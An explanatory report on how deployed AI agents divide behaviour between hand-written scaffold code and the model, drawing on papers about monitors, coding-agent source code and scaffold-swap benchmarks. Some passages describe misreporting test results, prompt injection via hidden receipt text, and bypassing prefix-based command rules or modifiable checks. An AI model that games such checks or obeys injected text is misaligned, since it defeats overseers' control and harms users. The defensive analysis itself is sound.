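# Hand-written scaffolds and learned components in deployed AI systems

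## How a deployed AI system is put together

A deployed AI system is a program in everyday use that contains a trained neural network. Coding assistants, customer-service agents and self-driving cars are examples. The network is the *model*. Its behaviour comes from weights, which are numbers that training adjusts over many examples, rather than from hand-written rules. The *scaffold* is everything around the model in the running product. This code assembles the model's input, carries out the actions it proposes, checks permissions, manages memory and filters the output. Most papers of 2026 call this a "harness", and *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) treats the two words as near-synonyms.

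A model's weights are data, so nearly all of the code in a deployed AI system is ordinary, hand-written software that people can read. People disagree about whether this means the system's behaviour is designed, because the software and the model are made in different ways. Programmers write software to do particular things, but many people who work on neural networks say that a model is grown, since training shapes it and no one specifies the result.

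The question is easier to answer one behaviour at a time. Finding the part of the product that determines a given behaviour requires some knowledge of how the parts pass work to each other.

### The agent loop

An *agent* is a model in a scaffold that lets it take actions repeatedly and see their results. The scaffold does this with a loop, which in outline looks like this:

```
history = [system_prompt, user_request]

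for step in 1 .. MAX_STEPS:
    context = build_context(history)       # scaffold
    output  = sample(model, context)       # model
    call    = parse(output)                # scaffold
    if call is None:
        return output                      # final answer to the user
    if permitted(call, history):           # scaffold
        result = run(call)                 # scaffold
    else:
        result = "refused"
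    history = history + [output, result]   # scaffold

return "step limit reached"
```

The *system prompt* is text written by the developer that comes before the user's message in the model's input. A *tool call* is structured output from the model that specifies something for the scaffold to run, such as a shell command or a database query. Before the scaffold runs a call, the *permission check*, here the function `permitted`, allows it, refuses it or (in many products) refers it to a person.

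The same turn in symbols, with hₜ for the history before step t:

```
cₜ   = B(hₜ)              build the context
yₜ   ~ p_θ( · | cₜ)       sample an output from the model with weights θ
aₜ   = P(yₜ)              parse the output into a proposed action
dₜ   = G(hₜ, aₜ)          allow or refuse
rₜ   = E(aₜ) if dₜ is "allow", otherwise a refusal notice
hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + (yₜ, rₜ)      append output and result
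```

B, P, G and E are code, and p_θ is the learned part. The tilde means that yₜ is drawn at random from a probability distribution, so the same history can lead to different actions on different runs. The model only emits text and has no direct contact with files, money or other people's computers. Its output affects them only when E runs.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's machine. In one example, the user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model's first output includes a shell command that prints the file. Codex runs the command, appends the file's text to the conversation and queries the model again. The turn ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call. The model's output therefore determines when the job counts as finished,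 and a step limit like the one in the pseudocode only caps the number of steps.

Hand-written parts can contain learned ones, which the symbols don't show. A model accepts only a limited amount of input, so when a Codex conversation passes a certain length, the scaffold replaces it with a shorter version. In an early version of Codex, the model wrote a summary. Codex now calls an OpenAI service that returns a compressed list, part of it encrypted. In both cases, B is a hand-written function that includes a step nobody wrote out as rules. G can likewise include a *learned check*, which is a permission check or filter that is itself a trained model.

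### Enforced, requested, left open

A property of the system's behaviour is *enforced* if code outside the model ensures it whatever the model outputs. It is *requested* if the developer asks for it in text given to the model, and it then holds only if the model follows the request. Behaviour that is neither enforced nor requested is *left open*, and the model determines it.

The test for enforcement is a worst case. Replace the model with a device that can output anything, including the most damaging sequence anyone could devise, and see whether the property survives. With φ for the property:

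```
φ is enforced  if and only if  for every sequence y₁, y₂, y₃, ...
                               the actions that the scaffold runs satisfy φ
```

The weights θ do not appear in this condition, so a developer can establish an enforced property by reading only the scaffold, and the property still holds when the company replaces the model. The condition covers all sequences, including unlikely ones, so a model that obeys an instruction 99.9% of the time in tests does not meet it. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) similarly defines a sound gate for tool-using agents as one that lets through only safe actions for every stream of proposed actions.

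For a small scaffold, a person can check the condition by eye. For a more formal check, *Tether* (2026) presents a policy engine for agents in which a safety claim becomes a theorem in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can verify. The proof is by induction on the sequence of actions: the claim holds at the start, and if it holds after some number of actions, it still holds after any further action the policy allows. A language model drafts the proof, which does not weaken the guarantee because the Lean checker rejects invalid proofs. The difficulty is in writing the right policy. The policy in Tether's benchmark has 24 rules plus many exemptions, and a proof about the rules can be valid even if the rules contain a mistake.

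*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes an agent's run as a path and points out that a prompt changes how probable the various paths are without ruling any out. Removing the email tool, by contrast, rules out every path that contains an email. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls rules that exist only in a prompt "Pretty Please" requests, and treats them as a mistake where the rule is definite and code could check it. Some rules are not that definite. For example, no short program can recognise sycophancy (flattering the user or agreeing too readily), so a developer who wants less of it has to rely on methods that work some of the time.

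A product can enforce a limit on some tools but not on others. Codex gives the model a written description of the *sandbox*, the operating-system isolation that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. The sandbox enforces a rule such as "write only in these folders" on commands run through Codex's own shell tool, even if the model ignores the description. But Bolin explains that Codex does not sandbox tools from outside servers, so those tools have to supply their own protection.

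### A refund assistant

In a hypothetical example, a shop puts an agent in charge of refunds and gives it one tool that can move money. The tool's code rejects any refund above $100 and stops paying after 1,000 refunds. The system prompt contains the instruction to refund only damaged goods.

The shop can lose at most $100,000 (1,000 payments of $100 each), however well or badly the model works. This limit also holds under *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads. For example, a scanned receipt might contain a line of white text stating that head office has approved every claim. The attacker may get the model to try to pay every claim, but all payments after the first 1,000 will fail.

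The shop's expected loss depends on how often the model grants unjustified claims. Say 2,000 customers ask for refunds, 500 with damaged goods and 1,500 without, and the average claim is $60. If the model grants an unjustified claim with probability q, the expected loss is 1,500 × q × $60, which is $1,800 at q = 2% and $18,000 at q = 20%. Even in the second case the shop pays only about 800 refunds in all, so the cap has no effect. The scaffold is the same in both cases. q depends on the weights, the wording of the prompt and the customers, and the only way to learn it is to measure it. A measurement on last month's honest customers may be a poor guide to next month's, once word spreads that white text works.

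A customer then asks for three refunds, of $100, $100 and $50, for a damaged lamp that cost $250. The instruction in the prompt allows the refunds because the goods are damaged, and the code allows them because each payment is within the cap. The developer never thought of this case. The model may split the refund as asked, pay $100 and apologise for the rest, or refuse, and it may respond differently to different customers who make the same request.

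Real systems have the same structure. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied simulated airline agents in a benchmark called τ²-bench, where the tools run any well-formed request. The cancellation tool checks only that a booking exists before cancelling it. The rules about fare class, timing and insurance are in a document that the model is supposed to follow. With gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old model, 78% of the failures were silent, meaning that the database ended up wrong and no tool reported an error.

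The researchers then added four short checks in ordinary code, each comparing a proposed change with one written rule before the tool runs. The success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 trials, and the gain was nearly the same in 750 new trials. Such checks added little in a retail version of the benchmark, where the tools already test their own preconditions, as would be expected if the gain came from moving rules out of the prompt and into code. With the stronger gpt-5.2, the checks still intervened in 43 of 250 trials. Some of these may have been false alarms, since one of the four checks had a precision of only 5% in the researchers' audit.

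If one of these checks crashes, the scaffold logs the error and lets the call through. Reddy and colleagues chose this so that bugs in the checks would not block legitimate requests. The strict test depends on how the code runs, not on what the developer intended, so the airline's rule is enforced only if no model output can make the check crash. The refund cap has a similar weakness if two payments can run at the same time and both read the counter at 999.

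### What a monitor can guarantee

Security researchers worked out the limits of this kind of protection long before language models. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider asked which policies a mechanism can enforce if it only watches a program's steps and stops the program before a forbidden one. Firewalls, operating-system kernels and G in the agent loop all work this way.

What such a monitor can observe limits which policies it can enforce. It observes one run, so each run must pass or fail the policy on its own. It has no access to later steps, so once it rejects the beginning of a run, it must reject every continuation, including those that would have corrected the problem. It must also reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. Policies that meet these conditions are *safety properties*, which require that some bad thing never happens. Monitors of this kind cannot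 enforce *liveness properties*, which require that some good thing does happen.

"No more than 1,000 refunds" is a safety property because a monitor can intervene at an exact step, the 1,001st refund. "Every customer with damaged goods eventually gets a refund" is a liveness property. However long a customer has waited, the refund might still come, so the run never reaches a point where it has definitely failed. Stopping the program would not pay the customer either. In Schneider's example, a monitor can forbid a seller who has taken payment to do anything except deliver, but the seller can still do nothing.

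Adding a deadline such as "within seven days" turns the promise into a safety property, because there is now a definite point at which it can be broken. Schneider shows that a monitor still cannot enforce such a deadline, because it can stop the program but cannot stop time from passing.

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) proved that a monitor able to hold back actions and insert its own can enforce some properties that are not safety properties, including certain liveness properties. At the refund desk, such a monitor could be code that pays the refund automatically once the warehouse system has marked an item as damaged. The refund is then guaranteed because code does that part of the job instead of the model.

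Ray examines what a check can still enforce when it must decide before an irreversible action. For example, a rule may require that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. A monitor that can hold payments back waits for the confirmation and then releases both. A check that must allow or block each payment immediately may allow one that is never confirmed or block an agent that would have confirmed it.

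The same paper separates rules by the information needed to check them. Code can add up the day's transfers to a recipient and compare the sum with a cap. But applying the rule "never email personal data to an unapproved address" requires judging whether a text contains personal data, and Ray treats whatever makes that judgment as fallible. If a learned classifier makes it, the system enforces only that no email leaves without the classifier's approval, rather than the rule the developer cared about. A stricter classifier lets fewer violations through but blocks more harmless emails, and any rule that uses the same information faces this trade-off.

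Other aims fail Schneider's conditions because they concern more than one run. Suppose the shop wants the assistant to ignore customers' names. Checking whether Ms Okafor's name affected her case requires knowing what the assistant would have done with the same claim from Mr Smith, and a monitor of her case alone does not have that information. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) applies this point to agents, arguing that guardrails which judge one run at a time cannot enforce aims that relate several runs to each other.

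Even for safety properties, the result holds only under conditions that an agent can easily break. The monitor must be able to stop the program and observe every relevant step, and the program must be unable to alter the monitor. Schneider warns that a program may contain many ways to send a message, some obscure, and that a rule against sending must cover them all. If the refund assistant later gets a second tool that issues store credit, the cap on refunds still holds but no longer limits losses to $100,000. Kaptein and colleagues note that an agent that can write and run code can in principle bypass its checks if they run in a process it can modify.

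A check can at least take earlier actions into account. Kaptein and colleagues give the case of an agent that reads a confidential database and then emails someone outside the company. Each action is permitted on its own, but together they cause a leak. Schneider's paper already contains a monitor for almost this situation. It has two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and forbids sending messages in the "file read" state. The monitor works, but it also blocks every harmless message that comes after a read.

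### Three measures of the scaffold's part

Arguments about how much the scaffold matters often run together three different quantities.

*Share of code* is the proportion of the product's source that belongs to the scaffold, or to some part of it. It reflects where the programmers' effort went. Barbaste and colleagues read the source of eleven coding agents and found that most of the code in the large products handles things other than completing the task, such as user interface, safety and extensions. In the refund assistant, two comparisons and a counter would produce the same $100,000 bound whether the program had 200 lines or 200,000.

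*Share of benchmark score* is how much of the system's success at tasks is due to the scaffold. Published scores don't show this, because they reflect both the scaffold and the model. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) cites a study that compared one coding agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet with another running DeepSeek-V3, which made it impossible to tell whether a difference in behaviour came from the scaffold or the model. A *scaffold swap* avoids this problem by running the same model on the same tasks in a different scaffold. It also requires *reruns*, repetitions with nothing changed, to show how much results vary by chance. Even then, a scaffold may help a weak model a great deal and a strong one hardly at all, in which case it has no fixed share of the score.

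The *range of permitted actions* is the set of action sequences that the scaffold allows, whatever the model outputs. The enforcement test examines this range, which can change with little or no change in the other two quantities. Deleting the refund caps shortens the program by a few lines and doesn't affect its score on a test set of ordinary customers, who never reach the limits, but it removes the ceiling on possible losses. The airline checks changed both the range and the score. Rewriting the system prompt can raise the score without changing the range.

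A small range is not good in itself. Schneider notes that forbidding additional runs never violates a safety property, so a policy that forbids every run satisfies every safety property but is useless. A short scaffold can have a very large range. Mini-SWE-agent, the simplest system in the study by Barbaste and colleagues, has a loop of roughly 100 lines and a single tool, the command line. Unless a sandbox restricts it, that tool lets the model do nearly anything that a person with the same user account could do by typing.

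## Coding agents: what eleven code bases contain

Coding agents are convenient for examining how much a scaffold determines, because most of them have public source code. Barbaste and colleagues compared eleven in July 2026. Four come from large model developers: Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex CLI (OpenAI), Gemini CLI (Google) and Mistral Vibe (Mistral). The other seven are open-source projects: OpenHands, Aider, mini-SWE-agent, Hermes, Pi, OpenCode and OpenClaw. The researchers included OpenClaw for contrast, because it connects an assistant to messaging services such as WhatsApp and Slack and passes coding jobs to other agents.

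The researchers read each system's source at one fixed release and did not run the agents, so the study covers how the products are built, not how well they work. They had kept copies of eight of the systems from April, so they could see what changed in three months. Claude did much of the source analysis and drafting, and the researchers say they checked the findings against the code. The July edition corrects several errors in the April one, so individual details deserve some caution.

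Anyone can repeat the check for ten of the eleven systems, but not for Claude Code, because Anthropic does not publish its source. *SDAD* (2026), a paper on software development with agents, reports that in March 2026 the public package for Claude Code accidentally included a source map, a debugging file that links the shipped program back to the original code. It exposed roughly 512,000 lines of TypeScript in almost 2,000 files. Barbaste and colleagues worked from a copy that circulated afterwards and call this the weakest link in their study. Claude Code had changed considerably by July, so the description of its internals below applies to the March version.

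### Seven subsystems

Barbaste and colleagues divide every scaffold into the same seven parts. The range within each part is wide:

| Subsystem | Smallest version | Largest version |
|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | mini-SWE-agent: a plain loop around one shell tool | OpenHands: a permanent log of every event, from which a session can be replayed or branched |
| Connection to the model | mini-SWE-agent: one library call and one prompt template | Hermes: five hand-built connections and profiles for 29 providers |
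| Tools | mini-SWE-agent: the shell | Claude Code: 43 tools, some of them loaded only when the model searches for them |
| Memory and context | mini-SWE-agent: a message list that grows without limit | Codex: notes carried from one session to the next, which an agent maintains |
| Safety and permissions | mini-SWE-agent: limits on steps and cost | Codex: written rules, a model that reviews requests, and a sandbox on three operating systems |
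| Orchestration of several agents | Aider: none | Claude Code: agents that start further agents |
| Extensions | mini-SWE-agent: any component with the right methods fits | Pi: a small core to which users add nearly everything else |

Mini-SWE-agent's 100-line loop is part of a repository of around 5,000 lines. Codex had about 1.12 million lines of Rust in July, with six-figure line counts for its connections to other programs, its plugins and a voice interface. Excluding tests, about three-fifths of OpenCode's code is for its terminal, web and desktop clients and the kit for building other clients.

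Products of similar size differ considerably in what they enforce. Codex and Gemini CLI have sandboxes for Linux, macOS and Windows, and Claude Code has one that users can switch on. Hermes is about as large as Gemini CLI but has no sandbox of its own, although it can run commands in containers or on remote machines. OpenCode, with about 578,000 lines, relies on permission rules. Size did not explain these differences in the larger July sample, although the researchers had suspected it did in April, when the two largest systems were also the two with sandboxes on all three operating systems. Pi's developers leave out a sandbox on principle, arguing in their documentation that a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary".

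The loops also differ in their hand-written rules for stopping. Gemini CLI stops a session after 100 turns by default and aborts after five identical tool calls in a row. OpenCode has no default limit on steps, but after three identical calls it asks the user whether to go on. Pi has no limit and no check for repetition, so its loop runs until the model stops calling tools.

### Five kinds of loop

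How much of the order of work comes from code is a separate matter from how much code there is. Rombaut examined it in 13 open-source scaffolds, comparing them on 12 dimensions. Aider, OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent are in both studies. Claude Code is not, because Rombaut required published source. He found five building blocks for the control loop:

- *ReAct* is the basic agent loop, with the model writing out a thought before each action.
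- *Generate-test-repair* runs tests on a proposed change and returns the failures to the model for another try.
- *Plan-execute* has the model write a plan before it carries out the steps.
- *Multi-attempt retry* starts the task again when an attempt fails.
- *Tree search* keeps several partial solutions, scores them and extends the promising ones.

Eleven of the 13 scaffolds combine several structures, and seven use ReAct as their main one. Aider, for example, prompts the model for an edit, applies it, checks the result for errors and sends any errors back to the model for up to three corrections.

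The building blocks divide the work between code and model differently. In a ReAct loop, the model's output determines each next step, and the code only carries it out or refuses. In Agentless, another system in Rombaut's sample, the code instead runs a fixed series of stages, which are locating the fault, writing candidate repairs and ranking them. The model supplies the content of each stage but cannot skip or add stages. Moatless Tools uses Monte Carlo tree search, in which an algorithm applies a written formula to the scores of earlier branches to choose which branch to extend next. The model still supplies the actions in each branch.

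The number of tools the model can call ranges from none in Aider, where the user navigates, to 37 in Moatless Tools. Even so, Rombaut found that every scaffold that gives the model any autonomy lets it read, search, edit and execute code. Mini-SWE-agent provides all four abilities through its shell, whereas 37 narrow tools without a shell could allow far less.

### A git push in Codex

Suppose a developer asks Codex to fix a bug, and the model, after fixing it, emits a call to run `git push origin main`. This command would use Git, the standard program for tracking versions of code, to publish the change to a repository that colleagues share. mini-SWE-agent would pass the command straight to the shell. In the July version of Codex, Barbaste and colleagues found four layers between the model's output and the push.

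*Written rules.* Codex compares the command with rules written in Starlark, a small Python-like language. Each rule gives the opening words of a command and one of three decisions: allow, prompt or forbidden. Rules can include test cases, which Codex checks when it loads the file. In the researchers' sample, a rule that allows `git status` includes a test that `git push` does not match it. If the developer's company has a rule forbidding `git push`, the call ends here.

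A rule of this form checks only the opening words of a command. The command `git -C app push` does the same job for a project in the folder `app` but begins differently, so the rule would miss it. A script named `release.sh` could contain the push and match no rule about git. To block every push with such rules, a company would have to foresee every way of writing one.

A hook is a program supplied by the user or the company. Codex runs it at set moments, such as before each tool call, which the hook can block. A hook can apply conditions that a prefix rule cannot express, such as which branch a push may go to. OpenAI copied the names of these moments almost word for word from Claude Code.

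If the command still needs approval, a separate model session called Guardian reviews it, and a timeout or malformed verdict counts as a refusal. Because Guardian is a learned check, this layer enforces only that commands needing approval don't run unless Guardian approves them.

*The sandbox.* On Linux, Codex's sandbox makes most of the disk read-only and can cut off the network. Without a network, the push cannot reach the shared server, no matter how the model phrased the command or what the earlier layers allowed. The sandbox also keeps the `.git` folder read-only, even inside a project where the agent may otherwise write. Git stores commits in that folder, so the sandbox also blocks the agent from recording a new version locally.

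The sandbox therefore comes closest to meeting the worst-case test for "no pushes", because it restricts what a command does rather than checking its text. This protection depends on the sandbox's settings. A user who wants some pushes to work has to open the network, perhaps with a rule that allows connections to GitHub. Because such a rule specifies only the host, it also allows pushes to any other repository there for which the machine has a password or key.

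None of the four layers determines whether the model proposes the push or what it does after a refusal. The model might report the problem to the developer or look for another way to get the change onto the server.

### Twelve behaviours sorted

The same sorting works for the rest of what a coding agent does. The table applies the three terms to behaviours that Barbaste and colleagues document. Each entry holds only for the products listed in its last column.

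| Behaviour | Status | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Shell commands write only in permitted folders | Enforced | Codex, by the sandbox |
| A session ends after 100 turns | Enforced | Gemini CLI, by a counter (default setting) |
| An edit fails if its target text is ambiguous | Enforced | Claude Code and Mistral Vibe, by the edit tool |
| A sub-agent gets no tool that its parent lacks | Enforced | Hermes, by code that compares the two tool lists |
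| No commits unless the user asks | Requested | Claude Code, OpenCode, Hermes |
| Read a file before changing it | Requested | Claude Code, Mistral Vibe, OpenCode |
| Add nothing beyond the task | Requested | Claude Code, Mistral Vibe, Hermes |
| Answer in fewer than four lines | Requested | OpenCode, in its default prompt |
| Which files to read first | Left open | Pi |
| Whether to tidy up neighbouring code | Left open | Pi |
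| How long an answer runs | Left open | OpenHands, with most models |
| Whether to refuse a harmful request | Left open | All eleven |

Some behaviours appear twice because products treat them differently. Mistral Vibe's prompt contains an instruction to leave alone whatever the user did not ask about. Pi's prompt, which is 30 or 40 lines long, has no such instruction because its developers expect users to write rules like this in their own project files.

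OpenCode's edit tool lets the model change a file it has not read, although the tool's description, which the model sees, states that this will return an error. Barbaste and colleagues searched the tool's source and found no code that tracks reads. The description may still work by giving the model a reason to read first, but a developer who trusted it would be wrong about what the product guarantees.

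Scaffold code can sometimes enforce part of what would otherwise be only a request in the prompt. Claude Code's prompt, at least in the version for Anthropic's own staff, contains an instruction never to claim that tests pass when they fail. Hermes has a check for a related problem. If the agent has changed code files and tries to finish without new evidence of testing, the scaffold rejects the final answer and continues the loop. The check can ensure that the model gets another turn, but the accuracy of its final account of the tests still depends on the model.

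None of the eleven system prompts contains an instruction to refuse harmful requests, which is the most surprising result in the table (last row). The prompts cover operational risks, such as destructive git commands and leaked passwords, but leave misuse to the model's training and any filter the model's provider runs. If a company replaces the model in one of these products, the product may refuse quite different requests even though the prompt, tools and sandbox stay the same.

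### Models inside the scaffold

Seven of the eleven systems (Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Mistral Vibe, Hermes, Pi and OpenCode) use a model to shorten the conversation once it passes a set length. OpenHands and Aider also use model-written summaries but implement them somewhat differently. Among the coding agents, only mini-SWE-agent keeps the whole history until space runs out.

Claude Code starts summarizing when the conversation comes within 13,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of the usable limit. The code removes images and groups the messages, a model writes the summary, and the code then restores up to five files. Gemini CLI starts at 50% of the model's limit and keeps the latest 30% of the history word for word. OpenCode uses a hidden agent with no tools, which must fill in set headings such as "Objective" and "Work State" and merge the new material into its previous summary.

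The code sets when a summary happens and how much recent text is kept verbatim, while a model writes the summary that replaces everything older. Suppose a developer starts a session by writing "Don't touch the payments folder" and then works for three hours. If the first summary omits that instruction, the agent may have no record of it. A later edit to the folder could then look like disobedience, even though the instruction was no longer in the model's input.

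Mistral Vibe reduces this risk with ordinary code that puts the user's earlier messages back beside the summary. The instruction then stays in the input even if the summary omits it, although the model may still not follow it. Hermes closes the old session and opens a new one linked to it, so the full history stays searchable, but this helps only if the agent searches for the right thing.

Gemini CLI also uses a model to repair failed edits. The main model proposes an edit as a pair of strings, the old text and the new. If the old text does not match the file exactly, the code tries looser comparisons, which ignore differences in spacing or accept a near match. If these fail, another model call rewrites the pair using the stated purpose of the edit, and the tool tries again. The change that reaches the file may therefore differ from the one the main model proposed.

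Other developers handle the same problem with written rules. OpenCode tries nine kinds of match in turn and accepts inexact text if it meets a fixed similarity threshold. Mistral Vibe dropped its older search-and-replace tool between April and July and now requires an exact match, so a failed edit goes back to the main model as an error. All three approaches eventually get most edits into the file, but a fuzzy match may land in the wrong place, a repair may change the meaning, and requiring an exact match takes extra turns.

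Some coding agents also use model calls to route requests or check the agent's work. In Gemini CLI, a classifier can choose which Gemini model answers a request, and after 30 turns a model checks whether the agent is stuck in a loop. OpenHands has an optional judge that reads a finished run and either accepts it or has the agent continue working.

### Did policy move out of the prompt?

Barbaste and colleagues argue that, between April and July 2026, rules about behaviour moved from prompt text, where they were only requests, to configuration, where the platform can enforce them. Their examples support this claim less strongly than they suggest.

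Their main example is the rule against committing code without permission. By their account, every prompt in the April sample that mentioned committing on the agent's own initiative forbade it. By July, the newest Codex prompts, for the GPT-5.6 models, did not contain the word "commit". In one passage the researchers write that a configuration setting, `codex_git_commit`, now governs this behaviour. In another they write that the setting only concerned how commits are credited, and that by July the code no longer used it. On the second and more detailed account, the rule was dropped from the prompt without a replacement, which leaves open whether the agent may commit without permission, except where a user's permission rules or sandbox happen to cover it.

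Mistral removed a "Never Commit" rule from Mistral Vibe's prompt in the same period. The new prompt explains how to commit and includes a line that credits the agent as co-author. It also ranks sources of instructions in seven levels, from critical rules down to outside data, which the model should treat only as data. Both changes replaced prompt text with other prompt text. OpenHands, the third example, had included instructions for committing since before April.

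In Mistral Vibe's plan mode, the agent is supposed to prepare a plan without changing the project. This restriction used to depend on the prompt alone. By July the code enforced it by allowing writes only to the plan file, and a request to leave the mode went to the user for review.

Codex's prompts used to be built into the program. Codex now fetches them from an OpenAI server, with separate prompts for each model and a built-in copy as a fallback. OpenAI can change the prompts without releasing a new version of the program, so someone reading the public source can tell what Codex enforces but can't be certain which instructions it currently gives the model.

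Barbaste and colleagues attribute the disappearing rules to developers' growing trust that models learn the norms in training. This is plausible and fits with newer models getting the shorter prompts, but a study of source code cannot confirm it. Someone would have to run old and new models without the rule and count the unrequested commits. Throughout the period, no prompt in the sample permitted the agent to push code or rewrite a repository's history on its own initiative.

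### The 1.6% figure

A widely repeated statistic puts "AI decision logic" at 1.6% of Claude Code and "operational infrastructure" at the other 98.4%. This began as an informal estimate but was presented as a research finding within a few retellings. It spread through *Dive into Claude Code* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, April 2026), a paper on version 2.1.88. Greyling's *98% of Claude Code Is Not AI* still attributes the number to "one community estimate", but the opening summary in the project's online repository, also titled *Dive into Claude Code*, omits that label. Semafor's *Research pulls back curtain on Claude* presents the figure as something the paper itself explains.

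The code base has about 512,000 lines, so the estimated 1.6% comes to roughly 8,200 lines. Greyling summarizes the larger part as permissions, context management, safety layers, extensions and session storage. The smaller part is presumably the main loop and the code that calls the model. "AI decision logic" has no standard meaning in software, so another reader could sort the same files quite differently.

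However the lines were classified, all 8,200 are TypeScript. The model's weights are on Anthropic's servers, and Claude Code sends the model text over the network. In this report's terms, both the 1.6% and the 98.4% are scaffold, and the count excludes the model, which chooses the next action.

The larger part also uses AI. The repository's summary describes it as "deterministic infrastructure" and includes permission gates and context management among its examples, but Barbaste and colleagues found model calls in both. A model writes the summaries that replace old history, and a trained classifier takes part in permission decisions.

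A component's share of lines can also change when its behaviour does not. Codex grew from 621,000 lines to about 1.12 million between April and July. If its central loop had stayed at 8,200 lines and run exactly as before, its share would have fallen from 1.3% to 0.7%. Adding a voice interface would lower the loop's share, while deleting the web client from a product like OpenCode would raise it.

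Small pieces of code can also have large effects. The software agency NineTwoThree gives an example on its blog, a secondhand source for the numbers. According to a comment in Claude Code's summarising code, 1,279 sessions had each failed at least 50 times in a row, and the retries wasted about 250,000 calls a day. Three lines of code, about 0.0006% of the code base, fixed this by stopping the retries after a set number of failures.

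## Swapping the scaffold and keeping the model: benchmark experiments

A scaffold's length in lines of code is a poor guide to how much it contributes to a system's results. Some published scaffold swaps doubled a model's score, while others changed it no more than repeating the run would.

### The case for large effects

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects published score gaps between scaffolds running the same model. The widest come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project that runs models in several scaffolds on common benchmarks. On a set of software repair tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent and 34% in HAL Generalist, and GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. SWE-Agent specialises in code repair, whereas HAL Generalist has to handle tasks of any kind.

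Another of their examples compares two specialised coding scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro, a set of long programming tasks, in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. This 9.5-point difference is larger than the 4.9-point spread among six leading models in the standardised scaffold.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 repair tasks from real software projects. xAI's Grok 4 model solved 58.6% of them in the SWE-Agent scaffold and between 72% and 75% in xAI's own scaffold. According to Zhang and colleagues, the scaffolds differed in their tools, context handling and logging. Because all three changed at once, it is unclear how much each contributed to the gap.

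Zhang and colleagues argue that the scaffold often affects scores on long tasks more than the choice among models of similar strength does. They tested GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in three scaffolds of their own, running each combination twice on 100 repair tasks. Going from the simplest scaffold to the fullest raised the three models' scores by 8.5 to 13 points. Within any one scaffold, the models' scores differed by 2.5 to 5 points. Measured by variance (the average squared distance from the mean), the scaffold's effect was 7.8 times the model's.

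Two features of the design made a high ratio likely. The researchers picked models that were close together on a leaderboard, which keeps the variance between models small. They also built the simplest scaffold without context compression, retries or error recovery, and few finished products would lack all three. Without the simplest scaffold, the remaining swap changes the three models' scores by 9, 5 and 1.5 points, which is much closer to the differences between the models. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the ratio of 7.8 holds elsewhere.

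### Reruns as the yardstick

Chance alone can produce a sizeable gap between two runs' scores. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points.

Liu and Han used this variation as their standard of comparison. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. They reran every model at least once, and reran five in all three scaffolds. The scaffolds differ greatly in design. At each step, mini-SWE-agent sends the model about 800 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, while Claude Code sends about 16,600.

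The researchers divided SWE-bench Verified into two sets. One contains the 45 tasks that annotators had rated as more than an hour's work, where a scaffold might matter most, and all seven models ran on it. The other contains the 447 remaining tasks that worked in their setup, of which they could score 445. Only four models ran on this set, but it has enough tasks to put a limit on small differences.

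On the 45 hard tasks, each scaffold came first with two of the seven models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied for first with the seventh. Averaged over all seven models, no two scaffolds were more than 1.5 points apart, and chance could account for all of these differences.

On the larger set, four models and three pairs of scaffolds give twelve comparisons. In eight of them, the 90% confidence interval rules out a difference of more than 5 points in either direction. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average across the four models, and the interval rules out an average difference of more than 2 points.

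Liu and Han also counted *flips*, tasks that pass in one run and fail in the other. On the hard tasks, a rerun flipped a median of 13% of outcomes, or about 6 tasks in 45. A scaffold swap also flipped 13%, while a change of model flipped 26%. Total scores change less because flips in opposite directions cancel out.

If each scaffold had its own strengths, then when only one scaffold solved a task in the first run, the same one should tend to be the only one to solve it in the second. The researchers checked this with two open-weight Qwen models. In twelve cases, only one of a pair of scaffolds solved the task in each run. It was the same scaffold both times in five cases and a different one in seven, about what coin tosses would produce.

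The results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash show how a single run can mislead. In the first run on the larger set, all three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference that would have looked like an effect of the scaffold on its own. Over both runs together, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

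The study could also miss real differences between scaffolds. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks would miss a 13-point difference about half the time. With 445 tasks, they would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five. A scaffold could therefore raise a single model's score by 2 or 3 points without the study detecting it.

### Exceptions and costs

Some differences exceeded the study's yardstick. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds. The researchers suspect the cause is how OpenCode handles responses that reach the maximum length. Claude Code prompts the model to continue when a response is cut off, but OpenCode does not. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended at the limit and 33 of them failed, most without any change to the code.

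Two follow-up tests did not fully establish the cause. On 73 tasks where OpenCode had hit the limit, raising the limit increased passes from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, a difference that was not statistically significant. Giving OpenCode the continuation message from Claude Code made no detectable difference, although this test covered only 41 tasks.

With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode did better instead, solving 27 of the 45 hard tasks in each run while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20, a gap of 14 percentage points. On the larger set, the two scaffolds' scores with this model were less than 2 points apart. A team that picked OpenCode because of its results with one model could therefore lose points with another model, or gain nothing on easier tasks.

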